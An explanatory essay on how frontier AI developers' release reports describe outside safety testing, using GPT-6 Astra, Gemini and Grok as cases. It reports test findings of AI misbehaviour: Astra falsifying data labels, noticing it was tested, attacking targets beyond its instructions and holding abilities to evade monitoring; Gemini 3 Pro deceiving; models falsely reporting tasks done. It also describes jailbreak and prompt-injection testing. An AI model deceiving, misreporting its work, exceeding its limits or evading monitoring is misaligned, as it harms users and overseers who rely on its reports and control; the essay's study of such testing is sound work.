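# Outside testing in frontier AI release reports: what it covers and what it leaves out

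## Who tests a frontier model before release, besides its developer

Outside testing is the examination of an AI model, before or around its release, by people who do not work for the company that built it. The practice developed around frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, which come from a small number of developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies test their own models and invite outsiders to test some of them. They usually mention the outside testing at launch, using terms such as "trusted testers", "external experts" or "independent evaluators". These terms cover work as different as a software company trying a model on legal work and a government laboratory trying to get it to carry out a cyberattack.

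### The release report and the road to launch

A release report is everything a developer publishes about a model at launch. The launch post presents the model to customers. The system card, which some developers call a model card, is a longer technical document on the model's tests, limits and safeguards. Many developers also have a safety framework, a published policy that names severe risks and sets out what the developer will do when a model reaches certain levels of capability. Developers may publish results under the framework in the system card or in a separate report.

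OpenAI released its flagship model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, consists mostly of benchmark scores, demonstrations, prices and praise from early customers, and mentions internal and external testing only in a few general phrases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives more detail. It covers forbidden content, health answers, factual errors, the model's obedience to its instructions and, at greatest length, its abilities in biology and hacking. The card also leaves material out. OpenAI describes the chapter on safeguards as a public summary of an internal report, which informed its leadership's decision to launch. OpenAI revised the card on three later dates that month, once to correct health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted, so anyone quoting a card should note the date of the version.

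Most outside testing happens between the end of training and the launch. Training produces checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model that may differ from the released one. The developer's staff test late checkpoints, and outsiders get access to one of these, often for only a few days. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes the process as a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting that leads up to the release decision.

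*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of frontier developers, describes two stages that developers typically follow within that cycle. They first assess whether the model is capable of contributing substantially to severe harm. If it is, they add safeguards and assess whether those hold. Outsiders can take part in either stage, and sometimes one organisation takes part in both. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, did so with Astra. For the capability tests, OpenAI switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers and also supplied a "helpful-only" checkpoint, a version that answers any request, however harmful. SecureBio then tested a version with safeguards on. OpenAI reports that this version refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the earlier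 GPT-5.6 Sol, while the share of harmless requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. These figures measure how well the safeguards work rather than what the model is capable of, so readers need to know which stage an outside tester's figure comes from.

### Four kinds of outsider

Developers use their labels loosely, so it helps to sort outsiders by what they do.

| Outsider | Who this is | What they typically receive | What they typically deliver |
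|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted tester | A selected person or organisation with early access | The model, to try on their own work | Feedback, sometimes a quotation for the launch post |
| External expert | A specialist whom the developer asks to probe a model or advise on a risk | A model to try, or a set of questions and documents | Ratings, survey answers, advice |
| Third-party evaluator | An organisation that runs its own tests and reaches its own conclusions | A checkpoint, sometimes with fewer safeguards or with its reasoning visible | Scores and findings, which the developer summarises; sometimes a separate report |
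| Government institute | A state body that tests models | Access much like a third-party evaluator's | Findings, which the developer may summarise in the system card |

Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, was an early tester of Astra. Its head of applied research said in the launch post that Astra separated documents from established records and pointed out unsupported assumptions. Few other outsiders comment on everyday quality, but this comment is a customer's endorsement on a sales page and gives no task count or failure rate. Harvey could fairly be called a trusted tester, but OpenAI's system card uses that term only for private red-teaming organisations, which deliberately try to make a model misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. Four of them tried to break through Astra's safeguards.

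Outside experts can help interpret a model's test results without testing the model themselves. When OpenAI introduced new biology tests for Astra, it surveyed 14 outside experts to help set provisional thresholds for which scores should count as a warning sign.

Third-party evaluators have more freedom. Apollo Research, which specialises in deception by AI systems, tested a near-final version of Astra for sabotage and concealment in six simulated environments. In one, a mock research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way, because it had only three days and because Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in about 41% or 51% of samples, depending on the setting. Apollo's ability to qualify a favourable result in this way shows that it has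 some independence, whatever its other constraints.

The main government testers are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). UK AISI built a new test for Astra around supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. The test gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. UK AISI added that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, which makes it hard to tell how it would behave outside one. Governments can also bring knowledge that companies lack, and the Frontier Model Forum singles out classified subjects as an area where outside help may be particularly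 useful.

NPR reports that in September 2026 Anthropic announced a newer arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, which gives third-party evaluators, called embedded assessors, employee-like access inside Anthropic.

### What the developers want outsiders for

The Frontier Model Forum gives third-party assessment three functions. One is confirmation, which means checking the developer's own work. An assessor may rerun key tests, review the test design, or review the whole argument from the results to the claim that the model is safe. For example, if a developer measures bioweapon risk with questions about laboratory protocols, an assessor would ask whether the questions cover the steps where would-be attackers fail or only general knowledge of microbiology. Each method has a limitation. Rerunning tests requires a nearly identical model and full records of the original procedure, which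 outsiders seldom get. A review of the design cannot catch mistakes that appear only when the test runs. A review of the argument relies on documents about how safeguards should work, but the safeguards may work differently in practice.

In robustness testing, the assessor chooses other methods to test the same safety claims. Examples include Apollo's environments, UK AISI's supply-chain test, and attempts to break safeguards with techniques a malicious user might try. Supplementation is closer to ordinary contracting. An outsider designs or runs a test for a developer that lacks a specialist or is short of staff during a busy period. The Forum notes that this work is less about evaluating safety claims. In a launch post, "external partners" could refer to any of the three kinds of work, but only confirmation and robustness test the developer's claims.

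OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sorts the company's own practice in a similar way. Independent evaluations, which correspond to what the Forum calls robustness, are open-ended. An outside laboratory applies its methods to an early checkpoint and makes a claim about a frontier risk. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, these evaluations covered long autonomous work, scheming, deception, planning biological laboratory work and offensive hacking.

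OpenAI's methodology reviews correspond to confirmation. Its example is gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download and retrain. To find out how dangerous a malicious user could make them, OpenAI's staff retrained the models to be harmful and measured the result. OpenAI then asked outsiders to criticise the procedure over several weeks, and gave them transcripts of test runs and details of the retraining. It changed its final procedure in response, recorded which recommendations it adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the others. OpenAI says it asked for a review instead of having outsiders repeat the experiment because few organisations outside the large developers have the computing infrastructure to do so. That reason is plausible, but the choice meant that the reviewers worked from evidence OpenAI had produced.

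The remaining form is probing by subject-matter experts. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI invited a panel of experts to work through biological scenarios they had devised, using a helpful-only model. They scored how much the model's guidance would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI distinguishes this from red-teaming because the experts were judging how useful the answers were, not trying to defeat a safeguard.

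The post also discloses OpenAI's terms for assessors in unusual detail. By default, OpenAI gives assessors access to models that it intends for the public. When a test requires more, OpenAI may provide early checkpoints, versions with fewer safeguards, selected internal results or the model's raw reasoning. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements. They may use their work in non-commercial research, but OpenAI reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and the contract excerpts require its written approval before publication. The excerpts also classify the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party assessors, though some decline, and states that payment never depends on the result.

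OpenAI defines third-party assessments as evaluations that bear on "critical safety capabilities and mitigations". The Frontier Model Forum uses nearly the same words and explicitly excludes general tests of model performance. Neither definition would cover an outside team that counted a model's wrong answers about tax law. OpenAI also mentions a network of physicians and a council on well-being, but lists them separately as advisory groups.

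### Four kinds of failure

Readers learn little from a claim of outside testing unless they know what kind of failure the testers were looking for. Astra can serve as the example for all four.

A dangerous capability is an ability, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, that could contribute to severe harm. OpenAI found one in Astra when its staff had the model attack a widely used web browser. Astra found previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working exploit in 29 hours. That version of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

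Harmful content is output that the developer's rules forbid, such as hate speech or instructions for self-harm. Over a long conversation, a user might hint at a plan to hurt himself, and Astra might end by describing a method. OpenAI tests for this with conversations in which no single message reveals the user's intention.

An ordinary error is a failure in normal use, with no ill intent from anyone. Astra might get a tax deadline wrong, give bad advice, invent a source or botch a task. OpenAI tests for factual errors by giving Astra old ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged as mistaken. It found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, but warned that error rates on such difficult cases do not show how often the model errs in daily use.

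Social impacts include bias, unequal performance, loss of privacy, environmental harm and poor labour conditions. Astra might rate two job applications differently when only the applicants' names differ. This example is hypothetical because none of the ten sections in the main body of the system card is devoted to bias or any other social impact.

The four kinds call for different tests. Testers measuring a dangerous capability want the safeguards off so they can see the worst the model can do. Testers checking for harmful content need to see what the model will produce when asked. Finding ordinary errors takes people who know the right answers in as many subjects as users ask about. Social impacts are often invisible in any single case, since each of the two job ratings might look reasonable until someone compares them. A laboratory that is excellent at one of these kinds of testing may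 be unable to help with the others.

Some failures can be seen as either severe risks or ordinary product faults. When a model exceeds its instructions, as Astra did in UK AISI's simulation, outside testers treat the behavior as a severe risk and study it alongside dangerous capabilities. But OpenAI also tests whether its models falsely report that they have finished a coding task, and to a programmer who relied on such a report, this is an ordinary fault.

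### From GPT-4 to the Seoul commitments

Outside testing once covered a wider range of fields, at least as reported. OpenAI had outsiders red-team its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, and that August it began recruiting external experts to examine GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. According to the GPT-4 system card, more than 50 experts took part, and their fields included fairness, law, education and healthcare as well as biological risk, cybersecurity and nuclear risk. OpenAI noted in the card that taking part did not mean endorsing its plans for the model. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became the third-party evaluator METR, separately tested early versions of GPT-4 for the ability to copy themselves and acquire resources.

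In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised internal and external red-teaming in areas including "misuse, societal risks, and national security concerns". Besides biological, chemical and cyber threats, the text listed bias and discrimination as examples of societal risks, so outside testers were supposed to look for social impacts too.

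Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to set thresholds for severe risks, to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", and to explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing risk. They also affirmed internal and external red-teaming for "severe and novel threats". The commitments list societal risks as a subject for research.

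## How release reports describe outside testing

At the Seoul summit, the developers promised to explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing risk, but each developer still decides how to word its explanation and where to publish it. Statements about a single model may be spread across the launch post, the system card, a separate report under the safety framework, and anything the testers publish. Some statements are precise enough to check, while others are so vague that they could describe almost any contact with someone outside the company.

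### Where to look

Launch posts tend to mention outside safety testing in a phrase or two. In the post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI mentions "internal and third-party expert evaluations" of the model's hacking ability and "rigorous internal and external testing" in connection with its safeguards. The post names no outside safety tester and refers readers to the system card for details. OpenAI also writes that "expert-led assessments" found that Astra could break into hardened browsers through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI's own staff carried out the browser attack described in the system card, though readers of the post might assume the experts were outsiders.

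Google was about as brief when it announced its frontier model Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, 2026. The Indian Express, in *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes Google's statement that it was "actively engaged in the U.S. government's voluntary process for pre-release model access". Google added that it would gather feedback from "early testers" while it adjusted the model's guardrails. Access does not mean that a test took place, so the statement leaves open whether a government institute had tested the model and, if so, what it found.

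The system card is the next place to look. The results from SecureBio, Apollo Research and UK AISI on Astra all come from OpenAI's card. Google splits the material between a short model card and a much longer report under its safety framework. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, counted 14 pages in Argon's card and 217 in its safety report. Samadi points out in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* that Google spread its safety claim for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro over a model card, a frontier safety report and a supplement on methods. Anyone who reads only Google's model cards could easily miss most of what it reports about outside testing.

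Model cards also rely on cards for other models. Google DeepMind released Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026, and the *Gemini 3.5 Flash* card refers readers to the card for an older model, Gemini 3 Flash, for known limitations. The *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relies in turn on the severe-risk results for Gemini 3 Pro, on the grounds that Flash was less capable and so unlikely to reach any danger threshold that Pro had not reached. The outside testers of Gemini 3 Pro had worked on an earlier version of that model. Google's reasoning is sensible for dangerous capabilities, since a weaker model is unlikely to be better at designing a weapon. It is less convincing for behavior such as deception, because a less capable model can still be less honest.

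The last place to look is the evaluator's own publications, which may cover one model or many. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research into more than 30 frontier systems over two years, in fields that include hacking, chemistry and biology. Because it reports trends across those systems, it is more useful for seeing how fast abilities are growing than for checking a particular launch. Evaluators may also be unable to publish freely. OpenAI's contract terms, for instance, require its written approval first, so a tester that has published nothing may still have findings.

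### Five questions to ask

Wherever a release report describes outside testing, a reader can ask who tested the model, which risk they examined, which version they had, what they found, and what the developer did as a result.

Readers need a tester's name to look up its expertise and ask it to confirm the developer's account. Labels such as "trusted testers" and "external experts" don't identify the testers. The MIT AI Agent Index, an independent catalogue of AI agents, quotes Google's statement that "external raters" help to red-team the Gemini app, and notes that Google doesn't name the third parties it mentions. An external rater could be a specialist or a contractor paid to score answers.

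A list of outside testers is most useful when it includes what each one examined. One entry in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) does this briefly for nine testers. METR, for example, looked at the automation of AI research, rogue replication and sabotage, while FAR.AI tried to break the safeguards on biology. A reader of such a list can see which risks had an outside tester and which did not.

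The version tested matters because it may have been an early checkpoint or had its safeguards switched off. For part of its work on Astra, SecureBio used a version with the safeguards off.

Developers sometimes report the size of a test but no figure for its outcome. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that outsiders used about 75,000 prompts to test the model on extremism and harms to democracy, but it describes the rate of overtly harmful responses only as "low". Some people would call a rate of 0.1% low, and some would say the same of 2%, but the first would mean about 75 harmful responses and the second about 1,500.

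Developers least often report how they responded to outside testers' findings. A developer might fix the problem, delay the launch, or decide that the finding does not matter and explain why. OpenAI's published response to the outside review of gpt-oss is a good example of this kind of reporting.

Two documents from xAI, the developer of the Grok models, fall between the vaguest statements and the most precise. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) attributes a finding about hacking to "third-party testing". The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes what outsiders tested but gives none of their findings. The table below applies the five questions to these and other statements, starting with the vaguest. "Not stated" means the statement itself gives no answer.

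| Statement | Who tested | Which risk | Which version | With what result | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra launch post: "internal and external testing" | Not stated | Misuse for hacking | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Argon launch post: feedback from "early testers" | Not stated | Not stated, beyond "guardrails" | The model in limited release | Not stated | Google says it will adjust the guardrails |
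| Grok 4.20 card: "third-party evaluators" | Not stated | Refusals, mainly on catastrophic risks; deception | An early snapshot | Not stated | Not stated |
| Grok 4 card: "third-party testing" | Not stated | Hacking | Not stated | Below the level of a human professional | Not stated |
| Gemini 3 Pro report: "third party evaluator(s)" | Not stated | Deception and sabotage | A similar earlier version | A "substantial propensity" to deceive in limited circumstances | Google's experts judged severe harm very unlikely |
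| Astra system card: Apollo's mock research task | Apollo Research | Sabotage and concealment | A near-final version | Falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs | The launch went ahead; Apollo called its evidence weak |

Of these six results, only Apollo's could be checked with the people who produced it, and only Apollo's includes a failure rate. The rate was so low that OpenAI had little to fix, but a reader could still ask whether OpenAI offered Apollo more time.

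The deception finding in the Gemini 3 Pro report is more troubling and harder to assess. Outside testers put the model in situations where it could gain an advantage by deceiving, scheming or sabotaging, and some tests checked whether it would mislead a user or developer about what it had done. Google's specialists accepted that users might occasionally encounter such behavior when the model carries out tasks for them. They argued that severe harm was very unlikely because Gemini 3 Pro was poor at acting stealthily and at understanding its own situation. Google supports this argument with its own tests, in which the model solved one of four stealth challenges and three of 11 on situational awareness. But Google does not report how often the model deceived anyone or what the "limited circumstances" were, which a company would want to know before letting the model handle its accounts.

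### Outsiders who did not test for safety

Release reports mention many outsiders who had nothing to do with safety testing. Besides Harvey, the Astra launch post quotes three other companies with early access. Jane Street, a trading firm, praises the model's code and trading intuition, Higgsfield AI says the model uses fewer tokens, and Cognition likes its clearer test reports. In comments Google DeepMind published for Argon's launch, the legal publisher LexisNexis refers to its "preliminary evaluations" and another early user to "early testing", both meaning tests of the quality of legal work. Google used almost the same words for the people who would comment on Argon's guardrails, so without context a reader cannot tell whether an "early tester" was testing the model's safety or its usefulness for work.

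An outside test may measure something other than safety, even when the report names the evaluator and gives a precise score. OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who calls Astra the best model the foundation has ever tested. The foundation is an outside tester, but its benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, measures how well and how efficiently a model solves unfamiliar environments. A high score is evidence of ability and does not bear on whether the model's safeguards work.

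Developers also run benchmarks built by outside groups, which can be mistaken for outside testing. Google ran SecureBio's virology troubleshooting test on Gemini 3 Pro and reported the score, and xAI did the same for Grok 4.20. Using someone else's questions makes scores easier to compare and the test harder to tailor to one model. But the model's developer still chooses the settings, runs the software and decides what to publish, so this is weaker evidence than a test that SecureBio runs itself, as it did with Astra.

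The Gemini 3 Pro report also describes other forms of outside help, and it mentions many more outsiders than actually tested the model. An unnamed third party worked with Google on its hacking challenges. Outside academics chair and staff the ethics committee that approved a 610-participant study of manipulation, although the committee operates within Google DeepMind. Panoplia Laboratories ran a randomised trial comparing novices who used language models with novices who had only the internet, to see whether the models helped with laboratory work related to a biological threat. This trial is closer to what people usually mean by independent evidence, and Google names the organisation that ran it. However, the participants used several other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, rather than Gemini 3 Pro, and Google had only preliminary results.

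### How the developers' habits differ

OpenAI describes safety testers vaguely in its launch post but specifically in its system card, which includes unflattering results such as UK AISI's.

xAI has become more forthcoming about procedure and less so about findings. In August 2025 it published a conclusion from its outside testers on Grok 4: they found that the model's ability to carry out a complete cyberattack was below that of a human professional. In the Grok 4.20 card of April 2026, xAI explains that outsiders tested the boundary between requests the model should answer and requests it should refuse, and that others audited it for deception and scheming. Both descriptions come shortly before a section headed "Results", but every figure in those sections is from xAI's own tests. The figures describe the released model unless xAI says otherwise, while the outsiders had an early snapshot.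 A hurried reader could easily take xAI's near-zero rate of harmful chat answers for something the outsiders had confirmed.

In an essay on a personal website, Samadi compares how four developers present their safety claims. Samadi finds that OpenAI's GPT-4 documents relied heavily on vivid examples of risk, while later documents from Anthropic on Claude 4 and from Meta on Muse Spark are much more explicit about thresholds, scorecards and external evaluations. For Meta this would be a considerable change. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published* reported in April 2025 that AI safety experts had criticised Meta's Llama 4 model card, which was similar in length and detail to a Google card that one governance expert had called "meager". More explicit documents are easier to question, but they do not guarantee that outside testers had enough time or freedom to find problems.

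Google gives a lot of detail about what its outside testers did and found, but very little about who they were. The Gemini 3 Pro report calls them "third party evaluator(s)" throughout, so readers cannot tell whether one organisation or several tested a given risk. On chemical and biological weapons, the testers concluded that the model might save time for people with technical training, but was of little use, and sometimes a hindrance, to those with less. On radiological and nuclear risks, they rated its potential for misuse as "moderate", the second of four levels from minimal to catastrophic. On sabotage of AI research, they found it more capable than earlier Gemini models but unreliable at complicated, multi-step attempts.

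In its sections on weapons, hacking and AI research, Google adds that the outside findings were consistent with its internal evaluations. It says the testers worked independently and used their own methods. Such agreement would be valuable evidence, but Google is the only source for it, and its own model was being tested. A discussion of Gemini 3 on the blog thezvi includes the complaint that known testers could at least confirm the basic facts at the time of release, even if their full reports took longer. Google does not explain in the report why it leaves out the testers' names. Some may have asked for anonymity, and those who work on nuclear risks could have good reasons to. It is harder to think of a security reason that would cover every tester in every domain, since OpenAI names organisations that do similar work.

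### The Gemini 2.5 Pro episode

Google's reticence had already caused a dispute in the spring of 2025. In late March it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a model card. On April 2 a spokesperson told Fortune that the model had undergone "pre-release testing", including internal development evaluations and "assurance evaluations", and that a report was "forthcoming" (*Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card*, 2025). A week later, Google had still not published one. The delay was awkward because the company had committed at Seoul to publish its models' capabilities and limitations and to be open about its risk assessments.

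PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, compiled a timeline of what happened next. On April 3 Google's head of product for Gemini told the news site TechCrunch that there was no card because the company considered the model an "experimental" release. By April 9 Google had not answered Fortune's direct questions about whether UK AISI had taken part in the testing. On April 16 Google published a card for the "preview" version, which PauseAI describes as essentially the same model. The card did not mention outside testing. On April 28 Google updated it to mention "third party external testers" but did not name them.

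PauseAI has an interest in the story, but Fortune's reporting supports its account of the missing card and Google's early answers. Google added the phrase "third party external testers" to the card between April 16 and April 28, when the model had already been in public use for weeks. The phrase does not show whether the outsiders tested the model before its release, in which case Google left them out of the first card, or afterwards, when their work could not have informed the release.

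In August 2025 a group of British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust. They objected to a "minimal" card without substantive detail on external evaluations and to the company's refusal to say whether government agencies had been involved (Fortune, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*, 2025). Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments, that its models undergo checks "by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Google thus named a tester for the first time, about five months after the release, but it did not say which model or version in the Gemini 2.5 family was tested, when, for what risks, or with what results.

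This sequence is hard to see in the documents today. The list on Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page gives only one date for the Gemini 2.5 Pro card, June 27, 2025, when it was last updated. Anyone using a card as evidence of what a developer disclosed at launch should therefore keep a copy from that day.

### What Google has named since

Google named some of its outside testers for Gemini 3 in a separate post on December 11, 2025, about three weeks after it published the Gemini 3 Pro report. The post, about Google's partnership with UK AISI, lists Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside experts who test Google's models, including Gemini 3 (Google DeepMind, 2025). Google did not match the three names to the findings in the report, though Apollo's speciality suggests that it was behind the finding about deception.

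In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) named four partners in a test of a smaller model from its Flash Lite line: the Singapore AI Safety Institute, OpenMined, MLCommons and AVERI, where Patricia Paskov works. The test was meant to address benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model has already seen the test questions and its score no longer reflects its ability. The partners used confidential questions in an encrypted environment, which keeps the questions from later models. Google called this the first "double-blind" evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model. The method could make outside scores more trustworthy, but this was a trial of the method on a small model, so readers can't learn from it who examined Google's flagship models for severe risks.

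Outside testing is more prominent in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which has a general section called "Independent External Safety Testing" and further sections with the same title under weapons, hacking and manipulation. A separate section covers work with "other third parties", which should help readers distinguish independent testers from outsiders who assisted Google in some other way. None of the four sections on independent testing is longer than two pages, which suggests that most of the 217-page report is Google's account of its own work. Length is a crude measure, though, since one page giving the tester's name, the model version and a failure rate would be more useful than ten pages of general description.

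### When a report does not mention outside testing

The Gemini 2.5 Pro episode also shows that a report's failure to mention outside testing is weak evidence that none took place. The April 16 card mentioned no outside testing, but less than two weeks later Google said that outsiders had tested the model, and in August it named one of them. If these later statements are accurate, outside testing had taken place by the end of April.

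A developer may also publish no safety report. Fortune reported that when OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it told reporters it would not issue one because the model was "not a frontier model". Readers cannot tell from that explanation whether anyone outside OpenAI had tested the model.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek's technical report on V3.2, a model from late 2025, covers the model's design, training and benchmark scores but contains no account of outside safety testing. DeepSeek may not have arranged any, or it may have arranged some and chosen not to report it. It also released the model's weights, so outsiders could test V3.2 without DeepSeek's involvement or knowledge. We can therefore say that DeepSeek reported no outside testing of V3.2, but we would need other evidence to conclude that nobody outside the company tested it.

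A release report's silence about outside testing is only weak evidence that there was none, even though developers have a reason to mention favourable tests, since independent approval is good publicity. Google had good reason to mention outside testers in April 2025, when it was facing public criticism over the missing card and reporters were asking specifically about UK AISI. Its first card still left out the outside testers.

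If a release report doesn't mention outside testing, it doesn't support any claim by the developer that the model was independently tested. A customer or regulator can reasonably treat the model as having no known outside testing and ask the developer the five questions directly.

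## Which risks the outside testers examine

A developer can truthfully say that many outsiders tested its model even if all of them looked at the same two or three risks. A reader can check for this by listing which risk each outsider examined, according to the release report, and counting the entries for each risk. Other readers can repeat the count from the same report, and anyone who would classify an entry differently can see how much that changes the totals.

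### How the tally works

The unit is one outside party examining one risk in one release. An organisation that runs six tests of biological risk gets one entry, while an organisation that examines both hacking and deception gets two. Each entry goes into one of eight columns:

- biological and chemical weapons
- cyberattack
- autonomy and AI research, meaning the ability to work for long periods without supervision, especially on building better AI
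- deception and misalignment (a misaligned model pursues something its developer or user did not intend)
- manipulation of people's beliefs or behavior
- harmful content
- ordinary errors
- social impacts

The share of entries in the first four columns is a rough measure of how far outside testing concentrates on severe risks.

An entry counts as "result given" if the developer reports what the outsider found, in numbers or words. It counts as "mentioned only" if the developer says the outsider took part but not what they found. Outsiders who advised on a risk without handling the model also get an entry, because developers often cite such advice as outside involvement.

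People who only supplied material for a test do not count as outside testers. OpenAI names several in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, and in each case OpenAI itself ran the test on the model. Gryphon Scientific helped write 60 questions on biological threats. Velocity Bio, a company that makes laboratory tests for drug discovery, supplied unpublished data on a human protein. Nineteen scientists with doctorates answered questions about laboratory protocols so that OpenAI could compare the model with human experts.

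The number of entries also depends on the document used. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a seven-point summary of Astra's safety published on launch day, mentions "internal and external jailbreak testing" but names no outside tester. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safety training. A reader using only this summary would record one entry, classed as "mentioned only", while one using the system card (version of September 29, 2026) would record twelve.

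### The tally for GPT-6 Astra

Besides SecureBio, Apollo Research and UK AISI, two other named organisations, Irregular and Gray Swan, tested Astra. Irregular is a security company that assesses the hacking abilities of AI systems, and it has published its own account, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Gray Swan develops tools for attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses. It tested Astra against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, an email or other text that the model reads while working for someone else.

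| Outsider | Column | Entry | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Biological and chemical weapons | Result given | A record score on a virology test and mixed results on others |
| 14 surveyed experts | Biological and chemical weapons | Mentioned only | They helped set provisional thresholds for new tests |
| 25 workshop participants | Biological and chemical weapons | Mentioned only | They helped define threats and choose what to test |
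| "Trusted third parties" | Biological and chemical weapons | Mentioned only | They gave feedback on confidential threat scenarios |
| Irregular | Cyberattack | Result given | Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges |
| Gray Swan | Cyberattack | Result given | An estimated 8.5% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts |
| Four unnamed red-teaming organisations (four entries) | Cyberattack | Result given | They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |
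| UK AISI | Deception and misalignment | Result given | Astra attacked forbidden targets in simulation and had abilities that could help it evade monitoring |
| Apollo Research | Deception and misalignment | Result given | Astra seldom falsified data, but the evidence was weak |

Of the twelve entries, four cover biological and chemical weapons, six cover cyberattack, and two cover deception and misalignment. OpenAI gives a result for nine of them, and the other three are all groups of advisers. On this classification, no outsider examined Astra for manipulation, harmful content, ordinary errors or social impacts.

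OpenAI tested for harmful content itself. It ran separate tests for users under 18 in six categories, including eating disorders, self-harm and sexual content, and reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all of them. It also simulated long conversations in which a difficult user talks about mental health or becomes emotionally dependent on the model. Child psychologists and clinicians could independently judge Astra's answers on these subjects, but OpenAI names no outsider who examined them. It also names no outside tester for health advice or factual accuracy.

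The empty column for autonomy and AI research is more surprising. OpenAI's safety framework tracks "AI self-improvement" as one of three categories of severe risk, and in 2025 outsiders had examined GPT-5's ability to work autonomously for long periods. For Astra, OpenAI reports only its own tests. In one, Astra had to find the causes of 41 real faults in OpenAI's research experiments that had each taken experienced researchers hours or days to resolve. It scored 78%, which OpenAI says is below its threshold for High capability. Outsiders could usefully check findings like this, because they spare the developer the safeguards that a higher rating would require.

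The contents list of OpenAI's system card for the earlier GPT-5.5 includes Irregular, CAISI and UK AISI under outside tests of hacking ability. Astra's card has only Irregular under that heading, although Astra is the first model that OpenAI rates at its highest level of hacking ability. UK AISI's tests appear under alignment and monitoring instead, and CAISI does not appear. OpenAI may have had more outside help with Astra than the card reports, possibly including tests by CAISI.

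On September 22 OpenAI added an appendix to the card for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it presents as lower-cost alternatives to Astra. The appendix describes many tests of the two models but names no outside tester of either. OpenAI judged them less dangerous than Astra, which makes outside tests of weapons or hacking ability less urgent. That reasoning does not apply to ordinary errors, because a weaker model may well make more of them.

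### Entries that were hard to classify

The four unnamed organisations, a third of the tally, were the hardest to classify. They looked for jailbreaks that would produce help forbidden by OpenAI's policies, which could describe a test for harmful content. But OpenAI reports their work among its safeguards against biological, chemical and cyber threats, and the only method it describes for rating a jailbreak's severity uses a hacking benchmark. The organisations may also have tested the biological safeguards, which would add four entries to the first column.

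The organisations may have found weaker jailbreaks that did not qualify, because a jailbreak had to unlock forbidden help without making the model much less capable. OpenAI's own automated searches, which could use Astra's private reasoning and the internal rules of its safeguards, did find new jailbreaks that produced help with developing attacks. OpenAI says it then took measures against them.

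Gray Swan's test covers attacks on Astra's users more than attacks made with Astra's help. A successful prompt injection might lead the model to steal its user's data or make an unauthorised payment. Someone intends this harm, so it is not an ordinary error, and cyberattack is the best fit among the eight columns. The 8.5% figure is for a version of Astra with safeguards on, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

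UK AISI's supply-chain test could go under either cyberattack or misalignment. It involved hacking, but UK AISI wanted to know whether Astra would go beyond its instructions, so the entry goes under misalignment. The choice does not affect the share in the first four columns.

A few possible entries are missing because the card is unclear about who was involved. OpenAI thanks no one by name for "prior feedback from expert reviewers" on its biological scenarios, and does not say whether the members of its Frontier Risk Council work outside the company. It also says that "internal and external teams" red-teamed dots, a set of always-on agents that run on Astra. Dots are a separate product with their own launch, and OpenAI does not distinguish what the outsiders found from what its staff found. The testers showed that dots should handle sensitive disclosures more carefully, and the exercise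 led OpenAI to revise its rules on when dots must ask for confirmation.

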